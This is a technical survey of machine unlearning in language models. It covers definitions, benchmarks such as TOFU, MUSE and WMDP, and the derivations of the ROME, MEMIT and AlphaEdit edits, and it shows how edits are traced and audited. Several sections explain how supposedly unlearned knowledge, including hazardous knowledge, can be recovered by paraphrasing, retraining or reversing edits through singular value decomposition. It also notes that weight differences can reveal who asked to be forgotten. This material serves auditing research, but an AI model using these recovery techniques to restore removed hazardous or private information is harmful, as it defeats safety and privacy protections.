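# Tracing, Auditing and Verifying Machine Unlearning in Language Models

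## What unlearning is meant to achieve and what would count as proof

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A language model learns to predict text from very large collections of text, and the unwanted data may be someone's personal details, a copyrighted book, or knowledge useful for building a weapon. A developer could leave that data out and train again, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that this is prohibitively expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Even finding what to leave out can be a lot of work when the training text runs to a trillion tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), as Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*.

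Most methods start from the finished model and alter its weights, the numbers learned during training. Locate-then-edit methods identify the weights that seem to store a fact and then rewrite them. Optimisation-based methods train the model further on a loss that penalises the unwanted content. Judging whether either kind of method worked depends on what the model should look like afterwards and how much of it the person checking can see.

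### The model that never saw the data

The standard definition splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The unlearned model should resemble the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the training procedure as A, which turns a dataset D into parameters θ = A(D). Removing the forget set from D leaves D_r, so the reference has parameters A(D_r). An unlearning procedure U takes θ, the forget set and possibly some retained data, and returns new parameters θ_u.

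Exact unlearning requires θ_u and A(D_r) to have the same probability distribution, which means the unlearning procedure must produce each possible model as often as retraining would. The unlearned model need not have the same parameters as any particular retrained model, because training is random and two runs on the same retain set with different random seeds give different models. Agreement on test prompts, however many, is not enough to establish that the distributions are the same.

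The best-known scheme for exact unlearning, called SISA, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model trained on the shard containing that record. Liu describes the appeal as "the algorithm is the proof", because the other models never trained on the record and so don't need to be tested for it. But the developer must choose the scheme before training begins, and Lizzo and Heck judge it rarely practical for modern language models because of the special training pipeline and storage it needs.

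Approximate unlearning is meant only to bring a model close to the retrained model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closeness in parameters from closeness in behaviour on inputs related to the forget set. Definitions for language models tend to use behaviour. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey, defines the task as finding the output distribution p_u that minimises a distance D(p_u, p\*), where p\* is the output distribution of the retrained model, and places no constraint on the weights.

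### One record, or a fact that many records support

If a little-known novelist wants a model to forget that they were born in Porto, and only one web page in the training data mentions it, then deleting the record and deleting the fact are nearly the same. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had such cases in mind in *TOFU* when they built a test around private individuals who appear in a single article. They remark that it is unclear what forgetting would mean for presidents and pop stars.

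Suppose the novelist wins a prize and forty newspapers print the birth city. A request that covers only the original web page then removes one of forty-one records. A model retrained without that page would still be trained on the forty articles and would probably still answer "Porto". An unlearned model that gives the same answer therefore meets the standard definition. If the novelist wants the fact itself removed, the forget set has to include the forty articles, along with interviews, translations and anything else from which the city can be inferred. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed. Liu gives the example of the association "Biden is the US president", which appears in news, books and casual messages, and also asks whether unlearning Joe Biden should extend to the colour of Biden's cat.

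It is also unclear what a model would say about Biden if it had never read that he was a politician. Liu points out that several answers are equally plausible and can produce very different measurements. For a widely supported fact, there is often no retrained model to compare with and no agreed account of what one would do. Researchers then tend to test whether the model can still answer questions, which is a different test from the one in the definition.

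### Trace, audit, verify

Suppose the developer updates the weights and the model stops answering "Porto". Tracing the update means explaining which weights changed, what they did before, and why changing them changed the answer, including whether the update overwrote the link between the novelist and the city or only made the model more likely to decline such questions. Auditing the result means measuring what remains, for example whether "Porto" comes back when the question is rephrased, or whether an instrument can still read it from the model's internal states. Verifying means proving a specific claim, such as "this web page no longer influences this model", to someone who does not trust the developer.

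Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A developer can have a complete list of changed weights and still not know whether a second copy of the fact survives in a layer the update didn't change. An auditor can run every available test, find nothing, and still fail to convince the novelist, who did not choose the tests. The novelist's suspicion is reasonable, since Xue and colleagues warn that a provider can show only the favourable results. They also cite work in which a model met one criterion for successful unlearning but failed another.

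An audit also has to distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it, where the model still holds the knowledge but stops expressing it. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intended, and report growing evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge often behave like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle level, where the internal representation is weaker but not gone, and reserves "true forgetting" for equivalence to a retrained model. No family of methods in the survey, which covers mainly gradient-based work up to mid-2026, meets that standard.

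Researchers disagree about when unlearning must remove knowledge and when suppressing it is enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues hold that hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting as a minimum, and that suppression is adequate for copyrighted text. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what an adversary can do. If a provider keeps the weights private and controls every query, suppression can hold for a long time. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the stricter view that removal is necessary looks right.

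### Where a model could keep a birth city

A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, is a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers move information between positions. Between them sit the MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table:

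MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

Here x is the vector that arrives from the residual stream. The layer compares x with each key kᵢ, a row of its input matrix K, by taking their dot product. The function f, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, converts each dot product into a coefficient mᵢ. The layer then multiplies each value vector vᵢ, a row of its output matrix V, by its coefficient, sums the results and adds the sum to the residual stream. The formula omits the bias terms that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes. Llama models compute the coefficient from two input matrices instead of one, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

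Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 per layer to see what text activates them. They collected the 25 training snippets that activated each key most, and graduate students looked for patterns in the snippets and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in a time range, another to text about television shows. Each layer combines many memories to produce its output, rather than keeping a single row for a word such as "Porto". A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top predicted word was not the top word of any single memory in it.

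One of several tools for inspecting these internals is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. To make a prediction, a model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by an output matrix E to get a score (a logit) for every word in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the vector at an earlier layer ℓ: p = softmax(E x^ℓ). Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can also apply E to a single value vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) and had annotators examine the highest-scoring words. In GPT-2, the annotators linked 37% of those words to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

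So logit lens readings are informative but noisy, and they depend on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The absence of "Porto" from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents it.

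A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state h (the vector at some layer and position) and computes softmax(Wh + b) over a fixed set of labels, such as cities. An auditor could train one on people whose birth cities the model should retain, then apply it to the novelist. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, cautions in its teaching material that someone must choose the labels beforehand and that a probe may detect information the model doesn't use.

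Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run or another model, and measures how the output changes. If a state from the original model makes the unlearned model output "Porto" again, that state contains something the answer depends on.

### Why a low score settles so little

The MLP formula shows how suppression and removal can produce the same answer. In a made-up example, a question about the novelist's birth city activates one memory with coefficient 2, and the memory's value vector has a dot product of 4 with the output vector for "Porto". The memory adds 2 × 4 = 8 to the score of "Porto", which multiplies that word's odds relative to an unaffected word by e⁸, nearly 3,000.

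One developer adjusts the key so that the coefficient on this question falls to zero. Another sets the value vector itself to zero. The memory now contributes nothing in either model, and both give identical outputs on this question, so scoring them on it can't distinguish them. But the first model still has the value vector, and a different phrasing or a little further training may push the coefficient back to 2 and restore all 8 points. In the second model, raising the coefficient would restore nothing because the value vector is zero, though another layer might still supply those points.

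In practice, a model may have learned to decline questions about the novelist, and as Xu and colleagues note, refusal alone does not prove that the information was removed. It may also give the wrong city while assigning the right one the same probability as before, because a generated answer shows only the top-ranked option. Maini and colleagues call this an "illusion of forgetting". *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that it would score low on almost any test. One unlearned model in the TOFU experiments answered a question about an author's career with "behind running running running".

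### What the benchmarks score

Four projects supply most of the shared tests, and they score mainly what a model outputs.

- TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions each. Birthplace is one of the details behind each profile. It scores the probability and wording of answers, and compares the unlearned model statistically with a reference that never saw the forget set.
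- MUSE, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built from BBC news and the Harry Potter books, scores verbatim copying, answers to questions, and signs that a text was in the training data. It also checks retained ability, large forget sets and repeated requests.
- WMDP, the work of Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A successful method lowers accuracy there while leaving scores on general tests alone.
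- OpenUnlearning brings the other three into one code base with nine unlearning methods and sixteen metrics. It also tests whether the metrics themselves can be trusted.

Later work, such as the methods paper *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), still measures forgetting on WMDP by question accuracy. However, Li and colleagues also tried linear probes on their unlearned model, and OpenUnlearning has optional tests that retrain, compress or probe a model.

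In TOFU and MUSE, the researchers choose what the model trains on, so they can build the retrained reference. WMDP has no such reference because it starts from models that other people trained on data nobody has fully listed. The reference matters because a model that has never seen the material usually scores above zero. Before Llama-2-7B was trained on TOFU's fictitious authors, it scored 0.36 on the benchmark's measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.98 afterwards. It scored above zero beforehand because answers share words with their questions and some guesses are correct.

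An unlearned model can also retain too little knowledge of the forget set. On one OpenUnlearning scale, where higher means less remaining knowledge, the retrained reference scored 0.31, while a method that combines reversed training on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97. The same method scored close to zero on privacy. If a model is unnaturally bad at one novelist's biography, an observer can infer that the biography was once in its training data.

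The privacy tests use a statistic called AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. In MUSE, the positives are texts from the forget set and the negatives are comparable texts that the model was never trained on. Each text is scored by how well the model predicts it. The retrained reference was trained on neither group, so its AUROC should be near 0.5. MUSE reports the relative gap between the unlearned model's AUROC and the reference's, and counts a large gap in either direction as a leak.

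Dorna and colleagues used the same statistic to test the metrics. They trained 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it, then measured how well each metric told the two groups apart. Word overlap scored 0.79, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen pair of one taught and one untaught model the wrong way round about one time in five. TOFU's "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities of false answers with that of a true one, did best at 0.95. None of these models had been trained to hide what they knew, which is a harder case.

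### What an auditor can see

Xue and colleagues divide the evidence for unlearning into behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's responses, and parametric evidence, which comes from its weights or quantities derived from them. A finer division is more useful for a particular audit.

| The auditor has | What this allows in the birth-city case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Asking for the city in many phrasings; comparing the probabilities of cities, if the provider reveals them | Whether a missing answer means suppression or removal |
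| Hidden states | Linear probes, the logit lens, activation patching within one model | Whether the city survives in a form these tools cannot read |
| Weights | Inspecting value vectors; retraining the model briefly to see whether "Porto" returns | What the update changed |
| Both model versions | Subtracting the old weights from the new; patching between versions | Which documents taught the model the city |
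| Training records | Finding the pages that mention the city; building a reference without them | Whether the records are complete and genuine |

The rows are not strictly ordered, because a regulator might receive training records but not the model's weights. Shankar and colleagues find that most published evaluations assume an adversary who can only send prompts, and they consider this assumption too mild for most real deployments. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, and often the earlier version as well.

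The novelist usually has only the model's outputs, while the developer has everything listed in the table and a stake in the result. Giving the novelist the final weights would narrow that gap but not close it, because different datasets can produce the same model. Liu gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that lie exactly on it. Removing one point leaves the line unchanged, so nobody can tell from the line whether that point was ever in the data.

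## What edits and gradient updates write into the weights

Subtracting a model's weights before an update from its weights afterwards gives the exact change. What an inspector can learn from that change depends on how the developer computed it. A locate-then-edit method uses a short formula, so an inspector who knows the formula can work backwards from the change to what the developer edited. Gradient training produces a change of the same shape, but without a short formula that an inspector could work backwards from.

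### A rank-one edit, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer, the output matrix W that holds the value vectors. Here the key k is the vector of all the layer's coefficients, whereas in the previous section a key was one row of the input matrix. The value v = Wk is the layer's whole output. ROME uses the key at the last token of the subject's name, for example the end of the novelist's surname. The researchers chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of activation patching whose usefulness as a guide to editing is disputed.

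Put the keys that the layer already handles into the columns of a matrix K, and their values into V. The derivation assumes that training picked W to minimise the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W KKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should return a chosen value v\* for a chosen key k\* and disturb the old pairs as little as possible. So the problem is to minimise ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier, here a vector Λ:

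L = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation, and most terms cancel:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so if it has an inverse,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint Ŵk\* = v\* gives the multiplier:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, and every row is a multiple of the same vector C⁻¹k\*. The matrix C records how heavily the existing keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller along the heavily used ones. Nobody has the full list of existing keys, so the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

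To get k\*, ROME places 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the resulting keys. To get v\*, it runs gradient descent on the layer's output vector until the model gives the new answer, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. ROME uses gradient descent only to find v\* and computes the new weights from the formula.

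The test used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After the edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should have left alone, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers to prompts that start from "the iconic landmark in Seattle". A developer who removes "Porto" from answers about the novelist would need another edit for questions that start from Porto and ask for novelists.

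### The same edit in two dimensions

Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The novelist's key is k\* = (1, 0), and the developer wants the layer to return the zero vector for it, v\* = (0, 0).

The layer currently returns Wk\* = (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 0). The denominator is 1, which gives Λ = (−1, 0), and the change is

Ŵ − W = [ −1 0 ; 0 0 ]

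with the semicolon separating the rows. The new matrix returns (0, 0) for the novelist, as intended. Now take an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit the layer returned (0.6, 0.8) for it, and now it returns (0, 0.8). It has lost the part of its value that lay along the novelist's key. ROME's formula makes this kind of damage small on average over the old keys, but it can't make it zero for a key that overlaps with the edited one.

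The difference matrix also reveals the key. Its only non-zero row is −1 times (1, 0), which is the novelist's key up to sign and scale. When C isn't the identity, the rows are multiples of C⁻¹k\* instead, and an inspector can multiply by an estimate of C to remove the C⁻¹ factor. The inspector could then run candidate names through the model and see whose key matches. This is about as much as an auditor could hope to learn from tracing, but it also means that a published difference could reveal who asked to be forgotten.

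If a developer also releases k\*, v\* and C, anyone can recompute the change and check that it matches the description. But the check covers only one layer and one key.

### Many facts, several layers, protected facts

ROME's constraint handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which drops the constraint and adds the new key–value pairs to the least-squares problem alongside the old ones. Let K₁ hold the new keys, M₁ their target values, and R = M₁ − WK₁ the gaps. The same steps as before give

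ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the statistic for the old keys, multiplied by a weight that the developer sets. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT. For unlearning the difference matters, since a least-squares fit is a compromise. In the toy example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's change has −0.5 in the corner instead of −1, and half of the novelist's old value survives.

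MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then updates the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and this target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

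Tracing gets harder with a hundred facts, because the change in each layer can have rank up to a hundred and each of its rows mixes a hundred keys. An inspector can no longer read a single key off a row, but can still find the space the keys span and test candidate names against it.

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tackles the side effect on unrelated keys. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that these keys don't use, known as the null space. In practice it takes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues near zero, stacks them into a matrix Û, and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Since PK₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔP leaves the protected outputs alone:

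(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Within that limit, AlphaEdit solves for the best change:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit is also designed to leave undisturbed. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, the set of false statements introduced with ROME, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's.

Protecting a key can weaken the edit, as the toy example shows. Suppose the developer wants to protect the key (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the earlier change onto the directions that this key doesn't use turns its top row from (−1, 0) into (−0.64, 0.48). The protected key now returns exactly (0.6, 0.8), but the novelist's key returns (0.36, 0), so more than a third of the old value remains. AlphaEdit optimises the change under the constraint instead of projecting a finished one, so it can compensate with a larger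 change, though its objective also penalises large changes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues that in real models, too, the more an edited key overlaps with the preserved ones, the weaker the edit can become.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat everything up to 0.01 as zero. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit disturbs supposedly protected knowledge in Llama 3 8B and found that the disturbance grows as edits accumulate and often exceeds MEMIT's. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out, AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to keys that the sample doesn't cover.

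### Reading and undoing an edit without the original

The inspector in the toy example had both versions of the matrix, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually has only the later one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that classifiers can detect edited facts from hidden states and output probabilities, but this method requires a list of facts to check. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked what can be learned from the edited weights alone, without the original weights or a list of facts.

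ROME edits were easy to detect in the older models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where more than 80% of the rows in an update point the same way. Adding the update makes the rows of the edited matrix much more alike. For one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, their average similarity rose by more than 175 times its original value. An inspector can therefore spot the edited matrix by comparing it with unedited layers, without needing the original. In Llama 3, the rows of the update split about evenly between two opposite directions, so this method doesn't work. A second test worked even in Llama 3, though by a small margin. It removes the strongest components of a matrix one at a time and counts how many different continuations the model gives for the same text. Llama 3 gave an average of 1.84 with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited ones.

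To trace edits, Youssef and colleagues made 600 edited copies of a matrix and trained one other part of the model to output each edit's new answer when that copy was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the information had to come from the matrix. On ROME edits not seen in training, the method recovered the new answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 87% of the time for types of fact that were absent from training. A separate classifier predicted which of 30 types of fact had changed. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with under 4% for random guessing.

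This recovers the answer that the editor put in. Recovering the old answer takes another technique, singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength. A ROME update is a rank-one piece, and usually a strong one. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98). So Youssef and colleagues deleted the top few pieces and checked whether the edited model's next word matched the original model's.

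| Editing method | Model | New answer read from the weights | Original answer restored, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

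The results in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because they use the number of deleted pieces that worked best, which someone without the original answers wouldn't know. This hardly matters for ROME, since accuracy levels off after about ten pieces. It matters more for AlphaEdit on Llama 3, where the best number was 2,162.

An auditor using this method would find AlphaEdit's edits nearly impossible to read from the weight matrix, probably because the new answer is less dominant there. Most of the edits are still reversible, however, so a determined user could recover many of the old answers.

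An edit that erases a fact may be harder to undo than one that replaces it. Youssef and colleagues tested only replacements. In the toy example, erasing the novelist's value gives the matrix [ 0 0 ; 0 1 ], whose strongest piece is the direction that the edit never touched. Deleting that piece would destroy the wrong memory and leave the novelist's value at zero. This method of undoing edits depends on the edit adding something large, as writing in a new city tends to do.

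Reversal can also be selective. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made 100 edits to a model, then tried to undo 50 of them using the edited weights and the subjects and relations of those 50. The method learns which entries of each singular vector to shrink, rather than deleting whole vectors. On GPT-2 XL with ROME, reversal raised the model's agreement with the original model on the 50 target facts from 21% to 96%, while 74% of its answers on the other 50 stayed as edited. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the figures after reversal were only 50% and 57%. Edits can therefore remain partly separable inside one matrix, which helps with tracing but is a concern for anyone relying on an edit to keep something hidden.

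### Editing as a way to unlearn

A developer can use any of these methods for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five editing methods used this way with four standard unlearning methods. In one experiment, they tried to make Llama-2-7B forget 40 real-world facts it had learned in pretraining. Before unlearning, the model's answers had a word overlap of 0.82 with the correct ones. A good result is a low overlap on the targeted facts and a high one on the rest.

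AlphaEdit's overlap score was 0.08 on the forgotten facts and 0.69 on the retained ones. The best conventional method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 0.30 and 0.62. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on both, meaning the model had stopped working, and ROME and MEMIT did almost as badly. Rephrasing the questions raised overlap on the forgotten facts to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and 0.42 for the conventional method.

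ROME and MEMIT failed because so many separate edits pushed the weights too far. The researchers largely fixed this by joining five questions into each prompt, which reduced the number of edits from 80 to 16. They could do this because every forgotten question can share the same refusal. ROME then scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63 on a scale where 2 is perfect and 1 means a broken model or no forgetting. These scores were about level with AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above the conventional method's 1.60.

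The advantage didn't extend to facts the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. There, AlphaEdit made the model forget almost all the targeted facts (an overlap of 0.05), but the overlap on retained facts fell to 0.25. The conventional method scored 0.25 on targeted facts and 0.80 on retained ones. Some of the successes on pretrained facts also look odd. For example, when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the AlphaEdit model answered "204 years ago".

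These are strong baselines for output behaviour, which is all the main experiments measured. WISE, one of the two methods the study recommends, stores its edits in a side memory, and Youssef and colleagues class it among the methods that preserve the original parameters. The forgotten facts therefore remain in the main weights by design, regardless of how WISE scores.

### What the gradient losses ask for

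Optimisation-based methods train the model to minimise a loss. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as −L_f + λL_r, where L_f is the model's prediction error on the forget set, L_r is its error on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Below, p_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x, and E_f and E_r are averages over the forget and retain sets.

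Gradient ascent uses only the forget set:

L_GA = E_f[log p_θ(y|x)]

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the answer, and gradient ascent lowers it. Because log-probability has no lower limit, gradient ascent keeps changing the weights to reduce it long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which is why it so often ruins the model.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

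L_GD = E_f[log p_θ(y|x)] − λE_r[log p_θ(y|x)]

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It compares the current probability with that of the original model, whose weights are θ₀. Write r for the ratio p_θ(y|x)/p_θ₀(y|x), and σ for the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then

L_NPO = −(2/β) E_f[log σ(−β log r)]

The effect of the constant β is easiest to see in the gradient. Since σ(−β log r) = 1/(1 + r^β), the loss for one example equals (2/β) log(1 + r^β). Differentiating, and using the fact that the gradient of r is r times the gradient of log p_θ, gives

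∇L_NPO = [2r^β/(1 + r^β)] ∇log p_θ(y|x)

This is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight in square brackets. At the start r = 1 and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin with the same step. If β is 0.1 and the answer's probability has fallen to 1% of its original value, then r^β = 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.63 and the weight is 1.26/1.63 ≈ 0.77, so the gradient is still scaled to about three quarters of full strength. With β = 1 the weight would be about 0.02. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any r and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Li, Geng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but this does not rule out collapse.

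The ratio r covers the whole answer, so long answers behave differently from short ones. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, r falls to about one in a million and the weight to 0.4. A one-token answer whose token becomes half as likely keeps a weight of 0.97. SimNPO, a simplified variant, corrects for this by dividing by the answer's length |y|, and it drops the comparison with the original model. With its optional margin set to zero, the loss is

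L_SimNPO = −(2/β) E_f[log σ(−(β/|y|) log p_θ(y|x))]

The WMDP Benchmark proposes RMU for unlearning hazardous knowledge. RMU computes its loss on hidden states rather than on the model's answer. Let h_θ(t) be the hidden state at token t in a chosen layer, θ₀ the weights before unlearning, u a fixed random vector and c a scaling constant. For each text in the forget set, the loss averages ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens, which pushes the hidden states towards the same meaningless vector. For each text in the retain set, it averages ‖h_θ(t) − h_θ₀(t)‖², which keeps the hidden states close to their original values. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two.

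### Why the weight difference doesn't explain itself

All five losses specify a result, either how probable an answer should be or where a hidden state should lie, but not which weights should change to produce it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats how to modify parameters and which ones to modify as separate choices that developers can combine freely. RMU specifies both, with a loss and a rule for selecting the parameters to train.

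Different changes to a model's weights can produce the same output. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and its output is a × b. If the developer wants the output to be zero, setting either weight to zero works, and the loss on the output is the same. If the developer trains only a, then b stays at 1, and anyone who restores a gets the old output back. If the developer trains both at the same rate, they shrink together. In a real model, how the change is spread across billions of weights depends on the learning rate, the order of the examples and the layers that the developer left trainable.

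ROME's requirement for the edited key also leaves many possible matrices. In the two-dimensional example, returning (0, 0) for the key (1, 0) fixes only the first column of the matrix, and the second column could be anything. ROME uses the one matrix that changes the outputs for old keys as little as possible. An inspector who knows this rule can work back from the matrix to the edited key.

A single gradient step is readable too. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to an MLP layer's output matrix is the outer product of an error vector and the token's key. This is a rank-one matrix in which each row is a multiple of the key, just as in ROME. Training the toy matrix by gradient descent on the novelist's key alone ends at the same place as the ROME edit. But an unlearning run takes many such steps, usually in many layers at once, and averages each step over many tokens from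 the forget and retain sets. Each step changes the keys and errors that the next one will use. Common optimisers also rescale every entry of the gradient separately, which breaks up the rank-one pattern. The final difference in the weights is the sum of these steps, and there is no general way to recover the individual steps from it.

Knowing the unlearning loss is of limited help in interpreting the weight changes. RMU's target is a random vector, so finding it reveals nothing about what the developer wanted the model to forget. Gradient ascent has no target and only increases the loss on the text to be forgotten. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct forgotten text by comparing the model before and after unlearning, but this doesn't show what the changed weights used to do.

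A weight difference can be useful even if nobody knows what its entries do. Lizzo and Heck describe task vectors, which are the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from. Subtracting the vector for toxic text makes a model less toxic. A weight difference isn't readable just because it has low rank. Many developers impose a low rank by fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts the change in a matrix to a product BA of two thin matrices. Training sets both factors, and a row of A need not be the key for anyone's name.

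## What theory says the final weights can prove

The novelist often can't compare the weights from before and after an update, because they have only the later version and the developer's statement that the novelist's web page no longer influences the model. Even a perfect understanding of those weights might not be enough to tell whether the statement is true, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

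### One weight, two histories

Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to the mean of its training data. The records 2, 4 and 6 give a weight of 4, and so do 2 and 6 alone. If the person behind the record 4 asks for deletion, the weight will be the same whether the developer retrains on {2, 6} or does nothing, so nobody can tell from the weight which happened. Doing nothing meets the definition of exact unlearning here, since retraining would have produced the same model.

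In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that a definition of unlearning based only on parameters contradicts itself. If training with and without a record can produce the same parameters, those parameters are both unlearned and not unlearned. The researchers conclude that unlearning has to be a property of the procedure, and that the only evidence a developer can offer for checking is that it ran a particular algorithm.

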